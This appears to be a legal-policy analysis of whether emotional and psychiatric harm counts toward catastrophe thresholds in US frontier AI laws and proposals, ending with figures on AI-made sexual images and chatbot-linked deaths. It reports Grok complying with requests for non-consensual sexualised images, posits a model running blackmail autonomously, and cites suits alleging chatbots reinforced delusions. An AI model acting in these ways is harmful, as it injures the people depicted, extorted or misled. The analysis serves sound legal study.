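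That answer depends on the frontier model making the fake itself, but a blackmail system could divide the work. A frontier model might find the victims, write the demands and handle the replies while a small image generator made the pictures. Under California's bill, a covered model remained covered when combined with other software, and the bill excluded the resulting harm only if the model had not materially contributed to what the other software could do. The point about cost would then protect the maker of the image generator but not necessarily the developer of the frontier model.

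RobertM also pointed to an exclusion for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Many people already used free image models to make deepfakes, so RobertM thought the exclusion plainly applied. ChristianKl objected that no other source contained a deepfake of this particular victim. RobertM replied that, in the strictest sense, almost nothing interesting a model produces has existed before.

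RobertM's reply is a good objection to the strict reading, which would leave the exclusion with very little to cover. But ChristianKl had a more careful version of that reading. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous because of the knowledge in them, which a reader could find in a textbook even if the model's exact sentences are new. A deepfake is harmful because it shows a particular person, and it didn't exist until the model made it. "Information" is also an awkward word for a faked picture. ChristianKl probably had the better reading for the deepfake itself. The blackmail system is a further problem for RobertM because much of the harm comes from its threats and its publication of the images, and the exclusion covered only information.

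### Property damage and extortion in SB 53

SB 53 removed both openings ChristianKl had found. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the monetary part of the threshold requires more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Only property damage or loss now counts toward that amount, so a suicide or a ransom payment can no longer make other victims' distress count. The act also has no catch-all for other grave harms.

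The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyses an intermediate draft of California's bill, dated 8 July, which set the financial threshold at $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". That draft required death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and it would have counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used similar language, referring to "damages to rights in money or property".

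| Text | What the money threshold counts | Crimes that count when a model acts alone | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Damage" | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Yes |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | "Damages to rights in money or property" | Any penal law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | "Damage to rights in money or property" | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | No |
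| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final texts | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | No |

A victim with a good legal claim for distress has a right to money, but the wrong creates that right and does not damage it, so the 2025 drafts do not cover emotional harm indirectly in this way. None of the texts after SB 1047 therefore offers a convincing way to count distress towards the money threshold.

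SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which could help some deepfake victims. A celebrity's likeness has commercial value, so she could argue that widespread sexual deepfakes damage an intangible asset. But her claim would be for lost endorsements, and a private person whose likeness has no market value would add little to the damage total. Under the act, a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count as a loss of property. By expressly excluding one intangible loss, the legislature implied that others may count, but they must still be losses of property.

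SB 53 lists extortion as a crime, so the blackmail system's conduct qualifies if the system acts without meaningful human oversight. This requirement is stricter than SB 1047's "limited" oversight, but a system that chooses its own victims and sends its own threats should meet it. The deepfake website probably does not meet the requirement, and making a sexual image without consent is not a listed crime anyway.

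The definition lists kinds of conduct separately from kinds of harm, and an incident needs one from each list. This structure suggests that the legislature did not mean to count extortion's effects on victims, including fear, just by naming extortion as a kind of conduct. A blackmail campaign that terrified a million people but collected only $10 million would meet the conduct requirement but fall far short of the monetary threshold. It could still qualify if it led to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

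SB 53 also rewrote the exclusion that RobertM had relied on. The exclusion now covers information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, the act's term for any broadly trained, general-purpose model. A smaller AI model could count as the other source under SB 1047, which ruled out only covered models, but SB 53 rules out smaller models too if they are foundation models. The new wording also makes it harder to argue that an image of a particular victim was already available, because a deepfake of somebody else is hardly substantially similar.

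### Whether "serious injury" includes psychiatric injury

Emotional harm is more likely to qualify under the part of the threshold that counts people killed or injured. AGORA's text uses three phrases for injury and defines none of them. A catastrophic risk involves death or "serious injury" to more than 50 people. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or "bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury", the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

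The case for including psychiatric injury starts from these differences. The legislature used "physical" and "bodily" elsewhere, so it evidently could have used them in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it used neither. If "serious injury" already means physical injury, the word "physical" in the 24-hour rule is redundant. It also makes sense for the two rules to differ, because a call to the police within a day suits a physical emergency, whereas an assessment of what a model might do over its lifetime can include slower harms.

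Two further points support the wide reading. California courts have at times treated lasting mental disturbance as a bodily injury, so the unqualified term "serious injury" should be at least as broad. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The judges in the bee case relied on a similar duty when they read an ambiguous word to give wider protection.

An opponent would first argue that the surrounding words suggest "serious injury" means physical injury. The phrase appears beside death and the loss of property, and the conduct that must cause it includes nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and murder. The liberal-construction clause may do little to help the case for counting emotional harm, because it serves the act's purposes, and the legislature's findings illustrate those purposes with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

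The drafting history also weakens the argument that the different words carry different meanings. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the 24-hour rule among the committee's proposed amendments, while "serious injury" and "bodily injury" were already in the bill. The rule's phrase "serious physical injury" therefore probably came from different drafters at a later stage, who may never have compared it with the definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining contrast, between "serious injury" and "bodily injury", may only concern severity, so that a broken wrist might be enough to require a report to the state but not to count toward a catastrophe.

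The act is inconsistent in such lists elsewhere. It defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for developers' duties and once for whistleblower protection. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, counts under the developer definition only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the whistleblower definition also accepts damage to property. Perhaps the legislature intended this difference, but a judge who noticed it would hesitate to infer much from the absence of the word "physical".

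In the bee case, the California Court of Appeal described committee analyses as relatively direct evidence of what legislators intended. The analyses of SB 53 do not support the wide reading. The July analysis summarises catastrophic risks as those resulting in more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The same committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), puts the thresholds at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Neither summary mentions injuries, and the September analysis explains that the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, partly by tightening its definitions. A court would struggle to conclude that legislators who were narrowing the bill had added psychiatric injury without saying so.

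The narrow reading is therefore somewhat more likely, but the answer might depend on the case. Suppose that a model helps someone release a chemical agent, which kills ten people and leaves 60 survivors with post-traumatic stress disorder but no lasting physical harm. The act was written for this sort of event, and a judge might readily accept that the survivors have serious injuries. The same judge might resist counting the same diagnosis as a serious injury in 60 victims of blackmail. The argument for counting distress without a diagnosis is much weaker in either case.

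### New York's final text

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same limit to property and the same revised exclusion for public information. It also defines property as tangible or intangible and includes extortion. It uses "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk and "bodily injury" in its definition of critical safety incidents. The full text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses "serious physical injury" in its own 24-hour rule and excludes losses of equity.

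This similarity was deliberate. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and most of the amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Because New York's legislators adopted the three phrases for injury as part of a larger package, the argument that they chose each phrase for its precise meaning is even less persuasive than it is in California.

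New York also left out the instruction to construe the act liberally, which removes one of the better arguments for including psychiatric injury. But its findings mention catastrophic risks without California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so someone arguing against including psychiatric injury has slightly less evidence that the act's purpose is narrow.

Unlike California, New York may be able to settle the question without a court. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to adopt regulations implementing it. The office could try to use that power to explain what "serious injury" means. Developers might challenge a regulation that included psychiatric injury, but the office would at least be interpreting an ambiguous phrase. The money threshold leaves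 no such room, because the act plainly requires a loss of property.

No court appears to have decided whether either law covers psychiatric injury. New York's act is not yet in force, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so there may be few cases. An employment dispute could also lead to a ruling, because SB 53 lets certain employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk. If a developer fired a safety researcher who had warned that its model could cause psychiatric injuries on a large scale, a judge might have to decide whether the researcher had reasonable cause to think such injuries count under the law.

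## What a threshold sets off: duties, liability, immunity or a ban

Whether a victim should want her harm to count depends on what a law does once the total harm crosses the threshold. In California and New York, the threshold mainly determines what a developer has to study and report. Under other proposals, crossing it would expose the developer to penalties, protect it from lawsuits, or let the government stop a model's release. Because the thresholds look alike, people can easily take an argument for counting emotional harm under one law and apply it to another, where counting it would hurt the people it was meant to help.

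### Duties to plan, publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for a report. In both states, the threshold determines which risks the developer has to cover.

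The penalties are small. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes SB 53 as limiting penalties to $1 million even for incidents above the threshold. Strictly, the limit applies to each violation, meaning a failure to publish, report, be truthful or follow the developer's own framework. The developer is not penalized for the harm itself. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that bears these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue.

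If these laws counted emotional harm, a developer would have to examine how its model might assist mass blackmail or produce sexual deepfakes on a large scale, and publish what it found. That would take staff time and might distract from work on the risks of weapons or cyberattacks. Victims would receive no money from it, but they might benefit if it led to better safeguards, and a published assessment could later help a victim prove in a negligence suit that the developer had foreseen the danger.

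Reporting could also produce information that nobody now collects. Schwarcz and Wolff favour California's approach partly for this reason. They list chatbots that fail to alert anyone about a potentially suicidal user among the AI risks that are hard to observe and model. But counting emotional harm toward the threshold would add only a little of this information. A deepfake tool with 300 victims would probably remain below the threshold, so its developer would not have to report the harm as a catastrophe. Lowering the threshold for incident reports would produce much more information than widening the definition of catastrophe.

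### Liability and penalties for harm

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer broke the bill's rules, the attorney general could have sued for damages and a civil penalty. The largest penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, those limits would generally have been at least $10 million and $30 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told NBC News that SB 1047 was "more of a liability-focused bill", as Schwarcz and Wolff report. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer ever faced these penalties.

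Counting emotional harm would have mattered much more here than under SB 53. A developer that released a model without reasonable safeguards against automated blackmail could have broken the law, even if nobody was likely to die and the ransoms were small. But the conditions for the largest penalties did not mention emotional harm either, so the legislature would have had to amend the penalty section as well as the definition of critical harm for those penalties to cover mass humiliation.

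It is less clear that such liability would have prevented much harm. Schwarcz and Wolff expect developers facing greater liability to buy insurance, which would give insurers a large say in developers' precautions. They argue that this worked badly in cyber insurance, where insurers had little data on attacks, relied on questionnaires to judge clients' security, and often did not know which safeguards were most effective. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, some insurers doubled or tripled their premiums. Insurers helped limit what clients owed after an attack, often by bringing in lawyers early, but did not make attacks much less likely.

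Insurers would have even less information for pricing coverage of mass emotional harm, because many victims never report it and the cost of each case varies widely. This is a good reason to doubt that liability alone would make developers careful. It is a weaker objection to using liability to compensate victims, because a blackmail victim who receives $50,000 is better off even if her claim doesn't lead to a safer model. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would go further than SB 1047 by removing the need to prove fault.

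### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would use a similar threshold to remove liability. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model engaged in conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence. Creating such a weapon counts as critical harm only if it results in deaths, injuries or losses on that scale, although Tech Newsday listed weapons development as a critical harm in its own right.

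A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

The bill therefore protects a developer that was merely negligent. The protocol needs to give only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor its deployed models for critical harm. But the condition for protection covers only compliance before release, so on a literal reading the developer could neglect that monitoring after release and still be protected.

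Developers can also gain protection in several easier ways. A developer need not publish either document for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If a court found California's SB 53 similar enough, a developer already following it could gain immunity in Illinois at almost no extra cost.

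OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, Tech Newsday reported. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued for one set of national rules instead of a "patchwork" of state rules. The bill would stop applying if the federal government imposed overlapping requirements on frontier developers. Defenders of a shield can also argue that it rewards developers for publishing their safety plans and protects them from a single judgment large enough to bankrupt them.

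Immunity seems too generous a reward for publication, since California requires similar publication without granting it. The bill also creates a strange incentive at the threshold. If a negligent developer's model seriously injures 99 people, all of them can sue, but if it seriously injures 100, the developer may owe nothing to any of them. Anthropic (2026) opposed this kind of exchange in June, proposing that compliance with a federal safety regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

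SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. The frontier AI law that Illinois did enact is a different measure, SB 315.

### Why victims might want emotional harm left out

A liability shield may let a developer avoid paying for each harm added to the definition. The blackmail system described earlier fits the rest of the Illinois definition well because it commits extortion without human intervention. Suppose it has 10,000 victims, of whom 500 develop a psychiatric injury and 60 others take their own lives, and the total property loss is well below $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer was negligent but had published its protocol and report.

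If psychiatric injury does not count, the total is 60, which is below the threshold of 100, so the shield does not apply. The families and the other victims can try to sue under ordinary tort law, though the 500 would still face the limits on negligence claims for emotional harm, and the families would have to prove what caused the deaths. If it does count, the total is 560, and the developer is immune from claims over both the deaths and the psychiatric injuries, even though the change seems to recognise the 500.

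A lawyer for the victims would therefore argue that "serious injury" in SB 3444 means physical injury, and the developer's lawyer would argue that it includes psychiatric injury. In an enforcement case under SB 53, they would probably make the opposite arguments. The victims would get some help from the traditional rule that courts read a statute narrowly when it takes away an existing right to sue. But SB 3444 does not define "serious injury", so the developer would have a plausible argument.

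Leaving emotional harm out of the definition could help some survivors even when an event plainly crosses the threshold. Suppose a model helps someone release a chemical weapon that kills 150 people and terrifies thousands more. The shield covers liability "for critical harms", which the bill defines as deaths, serious injuries and property losses. A survivor whose only injury is fear could argue that her claim lies outside the shield. She might lose that argument, and she might have no claim under ordinary tort law, but if the definition included distress she could not make the argument at all. Because the shield gives immunity for the worst harms, people with lesser injuries might keep their claims while the bereaved lost theirs, which would be an odd result.

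The shield does not apply to the deepfake website because its human users direct the conduct, so the definition of harm would probably make no difference in that case.

### A government power to block a model

Under Anthropic's proposals, the threshold comes with a power to stop a model. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 recommended rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's figure) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to "significant death, injury, or damage", and recommended that lawmakers follow the definition in SB 53.

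Under the framework, a government agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the independent evaluation was inadequate, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The remedies would range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Separately, civil penalties for failing to evaluate models or report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue, so they could be far larger than California's.

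To bring the blackmail system under this power, lawmakers would have to count emotional harm and also add mass extortion or sexual abuse to the framework's list of risks. The framework concentrates on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. A blackmail system that does what its criminal owner intended is not out of control, and it doesn't have to break into any computer.

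The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October put some of these ideas into legislative text but narrowed the government's power. According to Stanciuc, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached the threshold, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., TechSpot reported. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge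 to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The monetary part of the draft's threshold probably covers only property damage, though press accounts make it look broader. Stanciuc describes it as more than $1 billion in "damage", Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) has "damages", and neither mentions property. Distress might count if the draft covered all damages. However, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the company took the threshold directly from California law. The monetary part of California's threshold counts only damage to property or its loss.

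Emotional harm could matter under the draft if it came from a listed source. Suppose a model was about to break into a chain of psychiatric clinics and publish a million patients' records. This would be a cyberattack, and the shame and fear could far exceed the financial loss. If the threshold counted distress, the department could ask a judge to block the model. In an urgent hearing, the judge would have to estimate the suffering of a million people before any of it had happened, and weigh it against the loss to everyone who used the model for something else. The case for a narrow definition is stronger here than for a planning duty, because a mistaken order would take the model away from all its users.

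### What the federal draft would do to smaller harms

A threshold on a blocking power also matters to people whose harm falls below it. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI described this as practically an order to withdraw public access, and as "a de facto licensing regime". The commentary includes no casualty figure or damage threshold. A bill that only added a new power above a threshold would leave people with smaller harms no worse off, but Anthropic's draft would also have restricted what other authorities could do.

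The draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to TechSpot. Read literally, the draft would prevent a federal consumer protection agency from suspending a model because it produced sexual deepfakes, although the agency might still seek fines. Hashim reported that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A state court might still be able to grant an order based on the harm to one deepfake victim, because that is a different ground.

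Cimino said the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and does not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. His claim about liability is plausible, because he also said the draft preserved state common law, which includes most negligence claims. His claim about other tools is harder to reconcile with the ban on suspension by other agencies. He mentioned national security powers and export controls as tools that would remain. Those might help stop a dangerous model, but they are of little use to someone whose classmates have made a sexual deepfake of her.

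Stanciuc reported that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Hashim names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 among the laws the draft would displace. A state law against sexual images of children would survive. A law protecting adults from deepfakes probably would as well, unless a court treated it as a rule about frontier models. But if California amended SB 53 to count emotional harm, the federal law would displace that amendment and the duties attached to it. Congress would then decide whether emotional harm counts, and it would have to pass a new law to change that decision, because the draft does not let the Commerce Department set its own safety standards.

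This went further than Anthropic's June proposal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, accepted displacing state law only in exchange for a strong federal law, and would leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. After the criticism in October, Cimino promised to revise the draft's language on state law. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. He was responding to a debate about whether they were too high, and did not suggest adding a new kind of harm. The draft remains a proposal that Anthropic shared with congressional offices.

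### Senate proposals of September and October 2026

In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to go to court before blocking a model. The Senate bill would also override state AI laws.

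The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody could check whether the bill had a numerical threshold or which harms it counted. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a duty to take reasonable precautions against "harm", and a possible power for the commerce secretary to demand proof of those precautions. Unqualified, "harm" in a statute could include emotional harm, but Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which makes a narrow definition more likely. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill.

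Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations. On 7 October she published a framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would have to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated self-improvement; and agents that escape secure testing.

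Emotional harm is absent from that list, but a separate principle calls for protections for children. If Congress kept this division, it could protect a child from a harmful chatbot without deciding whether her distress was part of a catastrophe. Auditors applying a standard could also test whether a model refuses to make sexual deepfakes, without having to add up the suffering of future victims. These details remain open because Cantwell's framework has no legislative text. A committee aide said the framework might become more than one bill and that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

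### Who gains and who loses

The table assumes that a case meets all of a law's other conditions, so the result depends only on whether emotional harm counts.

| What crossing the threshold does | Effect of counting emotional harm | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates duties to plan, publish and report (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Developers must assess mass emotional harm and report it if it happens | Potential victims, through better safeguards and information | Developers, through extra work and some risk of penalties |
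| Creates liability or penalties (SB 1047) | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent more kinds of harm | The state, and victims if damages reach them | Developers and their insurers |
| Gives immunity (Illinois SB 3444) | More events qualify for the shield | Developers that were negligent but published the required documents | Victims with a claim under ordinary tort law, including bereaved families |
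| Lets the government block a model (Anthropic's framework and draft bill) | The government can seek to stop a model over mass emotional harm | Potential victims | Developers and everyone who uses the model for other purposes |

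## When many separate harms count as one catastrophe

These effects follow only if the law also lets a court or regulator add the victims' harms together. An aggregation rule determines which separate harms can go into one total, and it can matter more than the kinds of harm a law counts. Suppose a frontier model, working without supervision for 60 criminals, arranges one murder for each of them over a year. California's definition lists both death and murder, and 60 is above its threshold of 50. The deaths would still probably not count as a catastrophe, because each murder is a separate incident. If California added emotional distress to its definition but kept the single-incident rule, most diffuse harm would remain outside the law for the same reason.

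### Incidents, series and twelve-month totals

The definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the deaths, injuries or property losses to arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model", but the act does not define "incident". Courts face a similar question in insurance, where many policies limit what the insurer pays per "occurrence". Many US courts count occurrences by their cause, so one cause with a hundred victims is one occurrence. A court using this approach might treat a long campaign by one AI system as a single incident. However, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words, so a developer could argue that they meant to exclude such campaigns.

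SB 1047 was looser about combining separate harms. Its clause on critical infrastructure covered a cyberattack or a "series" of cyberattacks, so damage to ten hospitals in ten separate attacks could have counted toward one total. Its clause on crimes by largely unsupervised models referred only to the model's "conduct" and did not limit that conduct to one incident or a set period. The bill did not specify how closely the acts had to be connected.

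The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), has the broadest rule. It counts harm from a single event and harm from "the cumulative operation of one or more AI models" of a single frontier developer over any twelve months. Harms to unrelated victims can therefore be added together if the same developer's models caused them within that period.

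### The ARCH Act

The bill defines catastrophic harm as harm that an AI model causes and that results in at least one of these outcomes:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety
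- damage to property of more than $1 billion in total over any twelve months

The twelve months can start on any date. If 55 people die between July and December and another 50 between January and June, the total is 105, even if neither calendar year reaches 100. The bill does not add deaths to injuries, so a developer whose models caused 90 deaths and 450 injuries would be below both thresholds. California counts deaths and serious injuries together. The bill also doesn't add deaths across companies, so two developers whose chatbots each caused 60 deaths would both be below the threshold.

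The most natural reading of "physical injury or illness" applies "physical" to both nouns, which excludes psychiatric illness as well as distress. A claimant could argue that "physical" modifies only "injury", so that "illness" includes diagnosed depression. An injury from self-harm is physical on either reading. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, refers to "serious injury" without the word "physical", but a court would follow the bill.

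The bill imposes strict liability by classifying the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for example if one fine-tuned another's, a victim can recover the whole sum from any of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that only deploy the model and people who only use it are not liable under the bill, though they may be under other laws. Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure.

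A separate rule covers models whose weights the developer publishes, which anyone can then download, run and modify. The developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that copies or modified versions caused within five years of the release.

The twelve-month rule also affects which models the bill covers. A model qualifies as a frontier model only if it can cause harm of this kind and scale. If the bill counted only single events, this definition would suggest a model able to help with a weapon or a major cyberattack. Because the bill adds harms together, a popular chatbot could qualify by talking to so many vulnerable people.

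An early victim's family would have no strict liability claim until the hundredth death, which might come months later or never. Until then, the family would have to rely on negligence or product liability law, which the bill leaves in place.

### Sexual images from Grok

The largest known episode of AI-made sexual images began in late December 2025. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok has a public account on X and posts its images there as replies. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single public request.

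In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of The New York Times reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, sexualised women.

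The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexual. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexual images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Both estimates count images rather than victims, and one person could appear in many images.

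X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later said nobody could use Grok's public account to show real people in revealing clothing. The abuse became less common but did not stop. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They had an AI model screen 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and one researcher reviewed the 2,643 it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, about 3% of those screened, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person shown. The researchers could not verify consent in the others, but the wording of the requests suggests that most users were asking for images of somebody else.

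The 3% is not directly comparable with the January estimates, because the researchers counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases and the nine most active for 20%.

### Sexual extortion

In sexual extortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of a victim unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 submissions about it to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Victims who gave their age reported losing a total of about $44 million. Even if one AI system had been responsible for every reported case, those losses would have been less than a twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold.

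AI's recorded part in this is small. About 2% of complaints about extortion of all kinds mentioned AI (1,764 of 89,129). The FBI gives no separate figure for sexual extortion. The true share may be higher, because victims may not realise that a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The FBI makes a similar point about investment scams.

Figures for children come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit whose CyberTipline takes reports from the public and from online platforms around the world. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 80,000 reports about sexual extortion. More than 50,000 reports in 2025 involved demands for money, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). These figures count reports, not victims. The FBI passes some of the complaints it receives to NCMEC, so adding the two organisations' totals would count some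 cases twice.

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after criminals sexually extorted them for money. In many of the cases it receives, an offender first uses a fake account to persuade a boy to send a real image. The deaths therefore show that sexual extortion can kill, but not that AI caused any of them.

The headline figure for AI needs the same caution. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports of child exploitation connected with generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had scanned AI training data for abusive images. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Of the remaining reports, more than 182,000 concerned offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

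### Deaths linked to chatbots

Most public information about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits, and most of these suits contain allegations that have not yet been tested at trial. In November 2025, families and users filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, and four of the people concerned had died by suicide, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (2025). By the end of that year, there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, according to the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026). The suits concerned ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide.

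The claims have since spread to other companies and other kinds of death. The plaintiffs' firm Edelson PC (2026) alleged in a suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid delusions of a man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. It also filed the first wrongful-death suit over Google's chatbot Gemini. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Four new private suits took the same approach as earlier ones, which a California court is handling together.

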